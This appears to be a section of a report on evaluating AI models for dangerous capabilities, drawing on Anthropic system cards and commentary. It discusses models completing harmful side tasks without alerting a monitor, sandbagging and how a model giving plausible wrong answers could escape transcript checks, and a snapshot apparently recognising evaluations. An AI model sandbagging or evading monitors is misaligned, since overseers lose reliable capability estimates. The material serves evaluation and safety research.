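Anthropic's recent cards describe evaluations that combine methods. For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for expert red teaming and for automated tests on known biological weapons, because refusals tended to lower the scores. It used the final model for automated tests related to novel weapons. Most of the people testing the model had access to extended reasoning, web search and research tools.

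Even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small share of dual-use and harmful biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. The company also says that this version may have made more overoptimistic plans and shown poorer judgement than the final model. Removing refusals therefore doesn't guarantee the best performance, and an evaluator should test both versions wherever refusals don't prevent it.

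The test results also depended on who was asking. Anthropic's science fellows needed their own expertise to phrase questions that drew useful information from the model, and errors were more likely to go uncorrected when users didn't know how to challenge them. A bound based on tests with beginners could therefore be too low for experts, which is a practical reason to choose testers with the same level of expertise as the people who might misuse the model.

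To test stealth, Anthropic instead used automated optimisation to find prompts that helped the model complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It then tried every prompt on every model and reported the highest score. Taking the best result suits a search for dangerous abilities, but it favours lucky runs. Testing the winning prompt again would show how much of the score was luck.

To look for sandbagging, Anthropic had a model grade 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version's biology tests and 300 from Mythos 5.1's cyber tests. No transcript scored more than 1 out of 10 for considering or performing sandbagging. This check would catch a model that wrote about holding back, but it might miss one that gave plausible wrong answers without explaining why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company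 believes and may recognise evaluations more often.

The later cards report similar methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of a helpful-only variant on covert influence campaigns. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again ran exercises in which experts worked with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that teams had serious problems with the product and its tools that weren't necessarily due to the model's abilities. A final estimate should correct for these faults in the set-up. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that Anthropic doesn't clearly state what result would have crossed it. Specifying that result before testing would make it harder to explain away a high score.

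Anthropic also uses tools that translate activations into text. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, their output suggested that an early snapshot treated a long emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Such a readout is a good reason to run another test. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, December 2026) says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although the company already bases some of its monitoring on them. A clean readout therefore doesn't prove that a model isn't hiding a capability.

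### Reporting a range

The final estimate should give a separate figure for each kind of access to the model. Suppose prompting solves 30% of the software-flaw tasks and fine-tuning solves 55%. People who can only prompt the model can reach at least 30%, and people who can fine-tune it can reach at least 55%.

To estimate how much higher the ceiling might be, the evaluator can use the gap that fine-tuning recovered in models with known abilities:

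ceiling = prompted score + (fine-tuned score − prompted score) / gap recovered

If fine-tuning recovered between 80% and 100% of the gap in those models, the ceiling is between 55% and 30 + 25 / 0.8 ≈ 61%. But on one of the hardened models in the last section, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, which would put the ceiling above 100% and so give no upper bound. The range therefore assumes that the test models closely match the real one, and that fine-tuning revealed the capability instead of teaching it. The evaluator should state both assumptions next to the numbers, along with the methods used, the effort spent and any causes that could have made several methods fail together.

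The pattern of results can also guide the next test. The readings below are inferences, and most patterns have more than one possible explanation.

| Pattern of results | What it suggests | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt works and the others fail | The capability is reachable without changing the model | Measure how reliable that prompt is on new tasks |
| Demonstrations work and instructions fail | The model misread the instruction or the format, or copied from the examples | Remove overlap with the answers, then combine both methods |
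| Prompts fail, but fine-tuning on a few examples works | The model probably had most of the ability already | Look for a better prompt, and check that the examples didn't give away a shortcut |
| Prompts fail, and fine-tuning needs many examples | Training probably taught part of the skill, or the set-up was inefficient | Try other learning rates, and estimate what the training would cost an attacker |
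| Steering raises the score and prompts don't | The prompts may be missing an existing ability, or the vector may only favour certain words | Score full answers, test random vectors and fine-tune |
| Fine-tuning helps on the training tasks but not on the test tasks | The model memorised answers, or it sandbags only on certain tasks | Swap tasks between the two sets and train again |
| Scores are low only on dangerous tasks | The model may be refusing or sandbagging, or may lack that knowledge | Use a helpful-only version, then fine-tune on the dangerous tasks |
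| Every method fails, but one cause could explain it | Weak evidence that the model lacks the capability | Add a method that avoids that cause, even a less effective one |
| Every method fails, including some that can fail separately and that worked on models with known abilities | The strongest available evidence of inability at this level of effort | Report the remaining chance of a miss, and retest when methods improve |
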